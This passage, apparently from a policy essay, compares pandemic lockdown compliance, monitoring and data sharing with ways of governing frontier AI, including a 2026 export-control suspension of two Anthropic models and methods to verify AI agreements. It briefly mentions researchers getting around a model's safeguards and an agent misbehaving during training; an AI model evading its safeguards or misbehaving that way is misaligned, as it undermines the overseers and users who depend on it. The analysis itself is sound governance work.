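In the United States, too, most of the change in behaviour was voluntary. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used phone location records of visits to more than two million businesses to compare businesses of the same kind in the same local area but on opposite sides of a county or state line, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Customer traffic fell by about 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them. People stayed away mainly because they feared infection, and more so where local deaths were higher.

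This method may underestimate the orders' effect. If an order in one county also alarms people in the next, traffic falls in both, and the comparison doesn't count that shared drop as an effect of the order. Even so, the effect would have to be several times larger than estimated to account for most of the overall decline.

Several studies examined how people who complied differed from those who did not. Van Rooij and colleagues surveyed 570 Americans in 35 states in April 2020. People were more likely to comply if they were practically able to follow the rules, had fewer opportunities to break them, had more self-control, agreed with the rules, and saw others obeying. Those who thought they were likely to be caught and punished were no more likely to comply. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, in which people probably overstate their compliance.

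Trust in government also mattered for compliance. Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) found that after lockdowns began, people in high-trust regions of Europe cut their non-essential trips more sharply than those in low-trust regions. In Britain, Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt followed about 51,000 adults from April to June 2020. When a person's confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic rose, their reported compliance tended to rise too.

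Even willing people often could not afford to comply. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys with almost 75,000 responses. Only 42.5% of people with recent symptoms said they had fully isolated. The rate was lower among people in financial hardship, parents of dependent children and people in key jobs. In a survey Bodas and Peleg ran in Israel in early 2020, 94% of people said they would isolate if the state replaced their lost wages, but fewer than 57% said they would if it did not.

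Petherick and colleagues (2021) examined surveys from 14 countries between March and December 2020. People gradually kept less distance from one another, which is demanding and tiresome, but wore masks more, which takes little effort and soon becomes a habit. Compliance therefore did not show the general collapse from "fatigue" that some officials had feared.

People who stayed at home in March 2020 were protecting their own health as well as other people's, so much of the compliance came from fear rather than government orders. By contrast, an AI company that holds back a model gives up revenue, and most of the danger it averts would have fallen on others. Unless a company is alarmed by its own systems, as OpenAI was, a government would have to rely far more on orders than governments did in the pandemic.

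### How much did lockdowns reduce infection?

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the evidence on masks, distancing, testing, border controls and other measures in August 2023. It found that lockdowns and distancing rules were repeatedly associated with large falls in transmission, and that stricter measures had larger effects. Studies typically estimated that stay-at-home orders roughly halved the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Almost all the studies were observational. Governments also usually imposed several measures at once, so researchers could seldom isolate the effect of any one.

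Herby, Jonung and Hanke reached a very different result in a meta-analysis that first appeared in 2022. In a later version, they estimated that the average lockdown in the spring of 2020 reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2%. Critics of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry have cited this figure.

The two reviews addressed different questions. The Royal Society included studies that simulate epidemics and focused mainly on transmission. Herby, Jonung and Hanke excluded these studies, looked only at deaths, and compared lockdowns with a policy of recommendations. They also defined a lockdown as any compulsory measure, so a country that only closed its schools would count. Their average is based on a handful of studies and changes depending on which are included.

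The estimated effect of a lockdown can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that *R* is 3 if nobody changes their behaviour, 1.3 if people are careful voluntarily, and 0.8 under a lockdown. The lockdown cuts *R* by 73% compared with no change, but by only 38% compared with voluntary caution. Even the smaller cut has a large effect because infections multiply. Starting from 1,000 cases, the sixth round of infection would produce about 4,800 new cases with voluntary caution and about 260 under a lockdown. If voluntary caution had already brought *R* down to 0.9, there would be about 530 new cases without a lockdown, and the lockdown would only halve that number. Orders therefore add most where voluntary caution is not enough to make the epidemic shrink.

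Estimates of a policy's effect are also less reliable when people voluntarily become more cautious at the same time. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that lockdowns in 11 European countries cut transmission by 81%, and that all the measures together averted about 3 million deaths by early May. Their model, like the one by Knock and colleagues, credited new policies with the effect of any such caution. Brauner and colleagues (2020) used data from 41 countries, whose governments had acted at more varied times. They found that closing schools and universities, banning gatherings of more than ten people and closing businesses with a lot of face-to-face contact each reduced transmission considerably. Adding a stay-at-home order to these measures had comparatively little further effect.

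Overall, the evidence suggests that compulsory measures substantially reduced infection in the first wave, especially where governments imposed them early. The evidence is much weaker on whether governments also needed to confine people to their homes once they had closed the places where people met.

### The costs and the backlash

The damage from lockdowns lasted longer than the orders. Britain's economic output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020, although some of that would have happened anyway because people were avoiding shops and restaurants. Children's learning losses are easier to attribute to school closures. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. Poorer children lost more, and pupils had not caught up by the time of the latest studies.

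New Zealand's policy saved lives but still lost political support. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the report of the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, examined the later part of the response, from February 2021. It described the key decisions as "very significant and far-reaching uses of government power" (quoted in RNZ, 2026). Simeon Brown, a minister in the government that took over in 2023, used the report to accuse the previous government of ignoring advice and keeping restrictions too long. Auckland had spent more than six months in lockdown, according to Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*. David Murdoch of the University of Otago draws a more constructive lesson from the commission, which recommended a standing pandemic law that defines in advance what a government may do, under which conditions and with which safeguards.

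In some places, courts, legislatures and voters limited governments' public health powers. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency declaration for its first lockdown, and the state had to cancel fines and refund those already paid. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 US states that had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers by September 2021. Pennsylvania's voters limited a governor's emergency declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested, because the workplace safety law of 1970 did not clearly authorise it.

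Governments often relied on the closest existing law because they had no time to write a new one. That was defensible in March 2020, but it left the measures open to legal challenge later, and in some places the next government facing an outbreak will have less power than the last one did. Advocates of AI restraint run the same risk if they secure restrictions through a hurried order on doubtful legal grounds.

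### What governments can order AI companies to do

On paper, the European Union has some of the broadest powers over AI companies among democracies. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, restrict them or withdraw them from the European market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act set these powers to begin in August 2026. California can fine a developer for breaking its transparency law, but the law does not let it block a model. In China, companies must register public chatbots with the authorities, who can suspend them.

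The US federal government had no such statute in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the companies agreed. Ten days later, the government used a different law to take two of the world's strongest models off the market.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), confirmed the order. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

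The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department require a single company, without warning or public consultation, to get a licence before exporting something. Officials had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the letter as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

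Export law fits the ban poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, although the ban covered foreigners from all countries. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order.

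The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the method could help produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported.

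The US Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access began to return the next day, after an interruption of nearly three weeks. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

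Anthropic thought the government's order was mistaken but obeyed it the same evening, whereas people in England left two-fifths of their COVID fines unpaid. A company is an easier target because it has a known address and a great deal to lose, and deliberate violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The government could also stop everyone's access in one place, Anthropic's servers, much as New Zealand could stop everyone at its border hotels. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where such physical chokepoints exist. Fable had one because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If a company has published a model's weights, people everywhere hold copies, and the government cannot recall them.

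The order was also much narrower than a halt to development. It stopped people from using two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop training the next one. It could have slowed research indirectly by shutting out foreign employees, though Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a law under which outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of compute. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. The law would also have to guard against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Favouritism was a concern in June because the government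 reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities.

By the time Commerce lifted the controls, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its own new model, GPT-5.6, and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. The government had requested these steps but had not ordered them. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to officials choosing the customers.

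## How was compliance monitored, and how could it be monitored for AI?

During the pandemic, governments needed to know whether their own citizens were following the rules and whether other governments were telling the truth about their outbreaks. They could monitor citizens through phones, police and surveys. To check on another government, they mostly had to rely on what it chose to report and on any other evidence that crossed the border.

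### Watching people

The quickest data came from phones. In April 2020 Google began publishing figures on how often people visited shops, parks, stations and workplaces, compared with a five-week period at the start of the year. It drew them from users who had switched on a setting that saves their location. Officials could see within days whether a city had emptied. But the figures measured movement rather than contact, so they counted a solitary walk in the park as a visit and missed a party held at someone's home if the host stayed in.

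Phone data also underrepresented some groups. Coston and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used American dataset against North Carolina voting records and found that it was less likely to include older and non-white voters. A health department that sent help wherever phone data showed crowds could have overlooked the people in greatest danger.

China used monitoring to decide who could move around. From February 2020, apps gave people a green, yellow or red code based on their travel, contacts and, later, test results, and guards at stations and shops asked to see a green one. The codes estimated a person's risk of infection, not whether the person had obeyed the rules. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou misused the system by giving red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks that had frozen their savings. Some of these customers had planned to protest. The authorities later punished five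 officials. In Singapore, ministers had promised to use data from the contact-tracing app only to trace contacts, but the government admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

Police records of breaches depend on where officers look and whom they decide to punish, so more patrols produce more fines even if nobody's behaviour changes. Britain's most notorious breaches took place in Downing Street. Police guard the door there, but the public learned of the breaches only when insiders talked to journalists in late 2021. The Metropolitan Police then investigated and issued 126 fines to 83 people for gatherings in Downing Street and nearby government offices.

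Surveys can cover private behaviour, but people don't like to admit breaking rules. Some researchers therefore used a list experiment, which splits respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless activities, and the other sees the same list plus a fifth item, such as meeting friends against the rules. Respondents say only how many of the activities they have done that week, not which, so nobody has to admit to breaking the rule. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of people broke it. If only 20% admit it when asked directly, about 10% of people broke the rule but hid it.

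Timmons and colleagues (2020) used this method in Ireland and found that direct questions understated how often people broke the rules. Larsen and colleagues (2020) found no such gap in Denmark, so the bias is not the same everywhere. Daoust and colleagues (2021) tried a simpler method in 12 countries. They worded the question so that breaking the rules sounded understandable, and more people admitted to it.

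List experiments are imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The method also doesn't reveal who cheated, so a government could use it to estimate how common cheating is but not to decide whom to fine.

### Grading states

Under the IHR, governments assess their own capacities every year by filling in a WHO questionnaire about their laboratories, surveillance, emergency planning and other areas. WHO publishes the scores without sending anyone to check them.

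After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, WHO added a voluntary check, the Joint External Evaluation. A government first scores itself in 19 areas. A team of outside experts then visits, usually for about a week, and agrees on the final scores with national officials. WHO intended the scores to help countries track their own progress, but politicians used them to compare countries.

The Global Health Security Index assesses countries without needing their permission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the research arm of The Economist. The first edition, in 2019, scored 195 countries by answering 140 questions from public sources. Using public sources allowed the index to cover governments that would never invite evaluators, but a country could earn points for a published plan even if nobody was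 able to carry it out.

### Did high scores predict fewer deaths?

The first studies agreed with the Independent Panel that preparedness scores did not predict how well countries fared. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both sets of scores with deaths up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the external evaluations (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Once Haider and colleagues allowed for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths, but the share of the population aged 65 or over did. The death rate was about 10% higher for each extra percentage point. The scores were also poor predictors of how quickly a country found its first case, which depended mainly on how many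 travellers were arriving from Chinese cities with outbreaks.

These comparisons had two serious flaws. First, well-prepared countries tend to be rich, so they have older populations and the laboratories to detect deaths from a new disease. Second, the results depended on when deaths were counted. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores were correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic (0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) also attributed the early results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics.

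*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries' preparedness index scores with deaths in the first 300 days of each country's epidemic. Before any correction, a 10% higher score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths. After correcting for uncounted deaths, it was associated with 7% fewer, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. After also correcting for age, it was associated with 10% fewer, with a range from zero to about 20% fewer.

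*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is the largest reanalysis, covering 183 countries. It uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. To adjust for age, it divides each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. After accounting for national income, a score 5 points higher on the 100-point index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

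The result warrants caution because it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to excess-death estimates from WHO or The Economist, which they said rely more heavily on reported deaths. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as disclosed on the GHS Index website, so they were testing their own organisation's product.

Wealth may also explain much of the link. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly disappeared when they analysed rich and middle-income countries separately. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so preparation may still have helped. But Ledesma and colleagues found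 that a general measure of government effectiveness was more closely associated with deaths than the whole index was (−0.60 against −0.39). The scores probably reflect how well a state works overall, and they are a poor guide to which of two similar countries will cope better.

AI companies now get grades for their safety practices too, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It bases them largely on published documents and the companies' answers to its questions. The early pandemic studies suggest that such grades could mislead, because a company that looks hard for dangerous behaviour in its models and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither.

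### Deaths, sewage and sequences

Governments reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts excess deaths for the same period at 22.1 million, or roughly two further deaths for every reported one. The gap widened as testing declined, from nearly one further death per reported death in 2020 to about nine in 2023. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* put excess deaths at 18.2 million by the end of 2021, when the reported total was 5.94 million. The model behind The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll* gives a 95% range of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths for the pandemic as a whole.

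The range is so wide because many countries don't keep good records of deaths. When The Economist built the model, it could find figures on total deaths for only 84 of the 156 countries with at least a million people. For the rest, it estimated deaths from more than 100 other statistics, using patterns learned mostly from richer countries. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full, while the flu and traffic deaths that lockdowns prevented lower the total. But even the bottom of the range is well over twice the official count.

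A government that barely tests for a virus still has to register deaths, because families need certificates for burials and inheritance. This makes total deaths harder to hide than COVID-19 deaths. In May 2021, Peru reviewed its records and raised its official COVID-19 toll from about 69,000 to about 180,000. WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India in 2020 and 2021, almost ten times the official COVID-19 toll, but the Indian government rejected the method. Excess death estimates still depend partly on governments, which compile the death registers, and The Economist warns that some may have changed how they do so.

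Sewage is harder to tamper with. Infected people shed fragments of the virus whether or not they take a test, so a few samples from a treatment plant can show whether infections in a city are rising. The samples cannot identify who is infected, and they give only a rough estimate of how many people are. Genome sequences can help link cases, because the virus picks up small copying errors as it spreads. Two patients whose viruses share the same unusual errors probably belong to the same chain of infection.

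Other countries used both methods to check on China in January 2023. China had just ended zero-COVID and stopped publishing daily case counts, and foreign governments feared that a new variant was spreading unseen. The European Union advised its members to test sewage from aircraft arriving from China and to sequence samples from passengers. The sequences matched variants already circulating in Europe. This monitoring did not require China's permission, but it worked only because infected people were leaving the country.

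### The search for the virus's origin

The IHR gave WHO no right to inspect anything, so it needed China's permission to investigate where the virus came from. WHO's members asked the director-general to look for the source in May 2020, but a team of international experts did not begin work in China until January 2021, under terms agreed with the government. They spent four weeks there, the first two in quarantine.

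The international team worked with an equal number of Chinese experts, who had done most of the underlying studies. The international team asked for the raw data on 174 early patients and received mainly summaries. They spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, but did not audit it. The joint report of March 2021 rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and transmission to humans through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, responded that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation.

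In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of its study of the virus's origins that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan, but China refused. That autumn WHO set up a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, which had to rely on what governments and scientists were willing to share.

Researchers found some of the most useful evidence almost by accident. In early 2023, Chinese scientists uploaded to an international database genetic data from swabs taken three years earlier at the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. A French researcher noticed the files, and colleagues abroad downloaded them before they became unavailable. Swabs that contained the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This showed that raccoon dogs had been in the part of the market where the virus was found, but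 not that any of them was infected.

The advisory group said in its report of 27 June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. But it could not investigate or exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on safety at the city's laboratories. China's government says it has shared what it has. Foreign intelligence agencies reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

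More than five years of work did not settle a question that better access in early 2020 might have answered. Some evidence, such as live animals in the market, was gone within weeks. A right to inspect would have been most useful at the start, before anyone had agreed that there was anything to investigate. It would not have guaranteed an answer, but refusing an inspection would at least have broken the rules.

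### Reports, residents and insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that what a company or country declares about its computing is true and that it is not doing anything undeclared. Health officials faced similar problems with inaccurate case counts and unreported outbreaks. The table matches the main ways of monitoring AI to their nearest equivalents in the pandemic.

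| Method for AI | Nearest pandemic counterpart | Most likely to miss | Tried by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Official case counts and self-assessments | Anything the company did not look for or left out | Yes, widely |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Experts visiting at a government's invitation | Secret projects elsewhere | Just begun |
| Whistleblowers | Wuhan doctors, Downing Street insiders | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but not under an AI treaty |
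| Chip records | Death registers | Older chips and forged papers | Partly, for export controls |
| Energy use and satellite images | Sewage testing | Small or disguised data centres | By researchers, for large sites |
| Inspection of data centres | The laboratory audits that WHO proposed | Sites nobody knows about | For exported chips, not under an AI treaty |

Company reports are weak evidence on their own, but the other methods depend on them. Without official counts to compare against, nobody could have calculated how many deaths governments missed. Similarly, if a company declares how many chips it owns and which models it has trained, others can test those claims.

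Evaluators inside the laboratories can do some of that testing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the employee-like access it promised in September. Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can demand narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

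These terms are better than those of the WHO mission to Wuhan, whose members had to agree on the text of their report with Chinese experts. People who work in a laboratory for months can see things that a published safety report would leave out, such as a test that staff skipped under time pressure or an agent that misbehaved during training. They might have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. But the companies invited them and can withdraw the invitation. They will also learn nothing about a laboratory that never let them in, including one run by a rival government.

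Whistleblowers can reveal what a company or state tries to hide, though they may suffer badly for it. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about a cluster of SARS-like cases. Police summoned him days later and made him sign a statement saying his comments were false. He died of COVID-19 in February 2020. The treaty banning biological weapons had no provision for inspections, and according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

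Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that are ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people share a secret and how loyal those people are. If each member of a secret project had a 1% chance of talking in any year, independently of the others, a team of 20 would have an 82% chance of keeping the secret for a year, a team of 100 a 37% chance, and a team of 500 less than a 1% chance. Frontier AI has so far needed large teams. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know, which would make whistleblower programmes less reliable.

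### Following the chips

AI chips are easier to count than infections because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the specialised memory they need. In principle, a regulator could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

Existing chips are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. As in the calculation of excess deaths, the gap is found by comparison with an independent figure, in this case the factories' total output. Identifying a chip's owner does not establish where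 the chip is, and Epoch AI had located the data centres that house only about 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large data centres.

The United States already relies on such records to enforce its export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate checks of shipping documents as low in effectiveness, since sellers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They are more hopeful about measuring how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays. Export enforcers do not use this method yet, and it only works once a chip is plugged in.

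### Finding a hidden data centre

Large data centres are easy to spot. One with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts. It missed every smaller one, though there were only four of those.

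Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that clusters get much harder to detect below about 10,000 chips, and that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if a state worked hard to hide them. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container and uses about as much power as any one of millions of ordinary businesses. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters, since the estimate is based on public research.

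The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips, but satellites can reliably find only groups about 600 times that size. An H100 can do around 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A thousand of them, too few for satellites to find reliably, could therefore reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A group of 16 would need about five years, so the rule is strict enough as written. Enforcing it, though, would depend far more on chip records and informants than on satellites.

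Monitoring also gets harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in just over two years. This is one reason the draft would restrict research as well as training.

### Inspecting the ones that are declared

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the most direct check is to visit them, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as possible now. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If 5% of the chips in a data centre were missing or fake, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those, regardless of the data centre's size. But inspectors would have to be able to recognise a fake. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to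 the server maker Super Micro had smuggled equipment to China and shown inspectors non-working replicas in its place. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that machines run, and to reserve visits for high-risk cases because they are slow and expensive.

States have often refused to let foreign inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, until the United States and the Soviet Union settled for satellites and other remote methods in the early 1970s. Inspections can also stop after they have started. Wasil and colleagues describe how the United States and Russia suspended visits to each other's nuclear sites because of COVID-19, and how Russia then refused to resume them.

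Inspectors could count every chip in a building and still not know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can run a permitted model or train a forbidden one. Training a large model usually requires chips to constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so one option in the draft by Scher and colleagues is to limit the speed of the connections between them. Baker and colleagues describe other methods, including chips that log their own work, devices that tap the cables between chips, and power meters whose readings should match the declared workload. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. Engineers have not yet built or seriously tested much of this technology, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around it until then.

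Monitoring under the draft agreement would begin before such devices are ready. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, supported by cameras and controls at the gates. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states could set up joint monitoring of the gates within two years, as was done at missile factories under a nuclear arms treaty. Members could also demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of secret research.

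Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because it can happen in a few people's heads and on ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, which target secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips and the spread of knowledge. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers have the same reason to lie in interviews as people who broke lockdown rules. A list experiment would not help much, because inspectors need to identify the particular laboratory that is cheating.

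### How much checking is enough?

Imperfect monitoring can still be useful. In the earlier stag hunt example, a country should restrain its AI development only if it is more than 70% confident that its rival will do the same. Suppose it is initially 50% confident, and its checks would catch a cheating rival 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, its confidence rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%, just above the 70% threshold.

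Several mediocre checks can together give a good chance of catching a cheat. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, three based on technology and three on people. If each had only a 20% chance of catching a cheat and all were fully independent, the six together would have a 74% chance. Real checks would not be fully independent, because a government prepared to fool inspectors will probably also watch its scientists closely and disguise its power use. The combined chance would therefore be lower, possibly much lower.

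A government can also refuse to cooperate, as China did over the laboratory audits. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country blocking inspectors has something to hide, and that an AI agreement could make such a refusal a violation in itself. The IHR contained no such rule. After July 2021, governments drew different conclusions from China's refusal.

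## What was shared across borders, and what was kept back?

China would not let foreign experts audit its laboratories in 2021, but a Chinese scientist had already given other countries the virus's genetic sequence, which was what they most needed to fight it. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai worked out the sequence on 5 January 2020 from a Wuhan patient's sample. Two days earlier, the national health commission had told laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without permission. On 11 January, Zhang's collaborator Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posted the sequence on a public website. The next day, the Chinese government released sequences from other laboratories and closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

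Anyone who had the sequence could start work on tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus. By 13 January, WHO had published instructions for a test designed in Berlin, and the American company Moderna and US government scientists had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

### Trials, vaccines and the limits of generosity

Doctors also pooled their patients. In Britain's Recovery trial, hospitals across the country randomly assigned patients to one of several existing drugs or to usual care. In June 2020 the researchers reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 given usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the death rate fell from 41.4% to 29.3%. A small trial would have missed the overall effect, because with 100 patients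 in each group the margin of error would have been about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the difference Recovery found.

WHO ran a similar trial, Solidarity, across borders. By October 2020, 405 hospitals in 30 countries had enrolled more than 11,000 patients. The four treatments it tested, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, had little or no effect on deaths in hospital. This result was also useful, because doctors had been giving patients hydroxychloroquine on very little evidence.

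Pfizer worked with the German firm BioNTech to make a vaccine, and AstraZeneca worked with the University of Oxford. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Canada shared data while they reviewed the results, which sped up approval, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*. Much of the work on vaccines went ahead without formal coordination between states.

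Scientists and companies shared across borders more easily than governments did, mainly because of what they were sharing. A laboratory that publishes a genetic sequence still has it, and gets credit for publishing first. Pfizer needed BioNTech's technology, BioNTech needed Pfizer's factories and capacity to run large trials, and both expected to profit. But a government that gives away a vaccine dose has one fewer for its own voters.

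Companies were much less willing to share knowledge that a competitor could use. In May 2020 WHO set up a pool for sharing patents and manufacturing know-how, but none of the leading vaccine makers joined. That October, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents on COVID-19 products. WTO members took until June 2022 to agree on a much narrower waiver for vaccines.

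AI companies also share selectively. They publish some safety research, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and released the results. But according to Just Security, American companies are not working together to stop foreign laboratories from copying their models' abilities, partly because they fear antitrust law. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether laboratories can collaborate on safety standards.

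Even with clearer rules, some AI safety work would be harder to share than a genome. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a company gives up an advantage by publishing it. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as defenders. Publishing the genome also carried some risk of misuse, since Swiss researchers used it to rebuild the live virus within weeks. But few laboratories could do that, and by then the virus was already spreading.

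### How COVAX was meant to work

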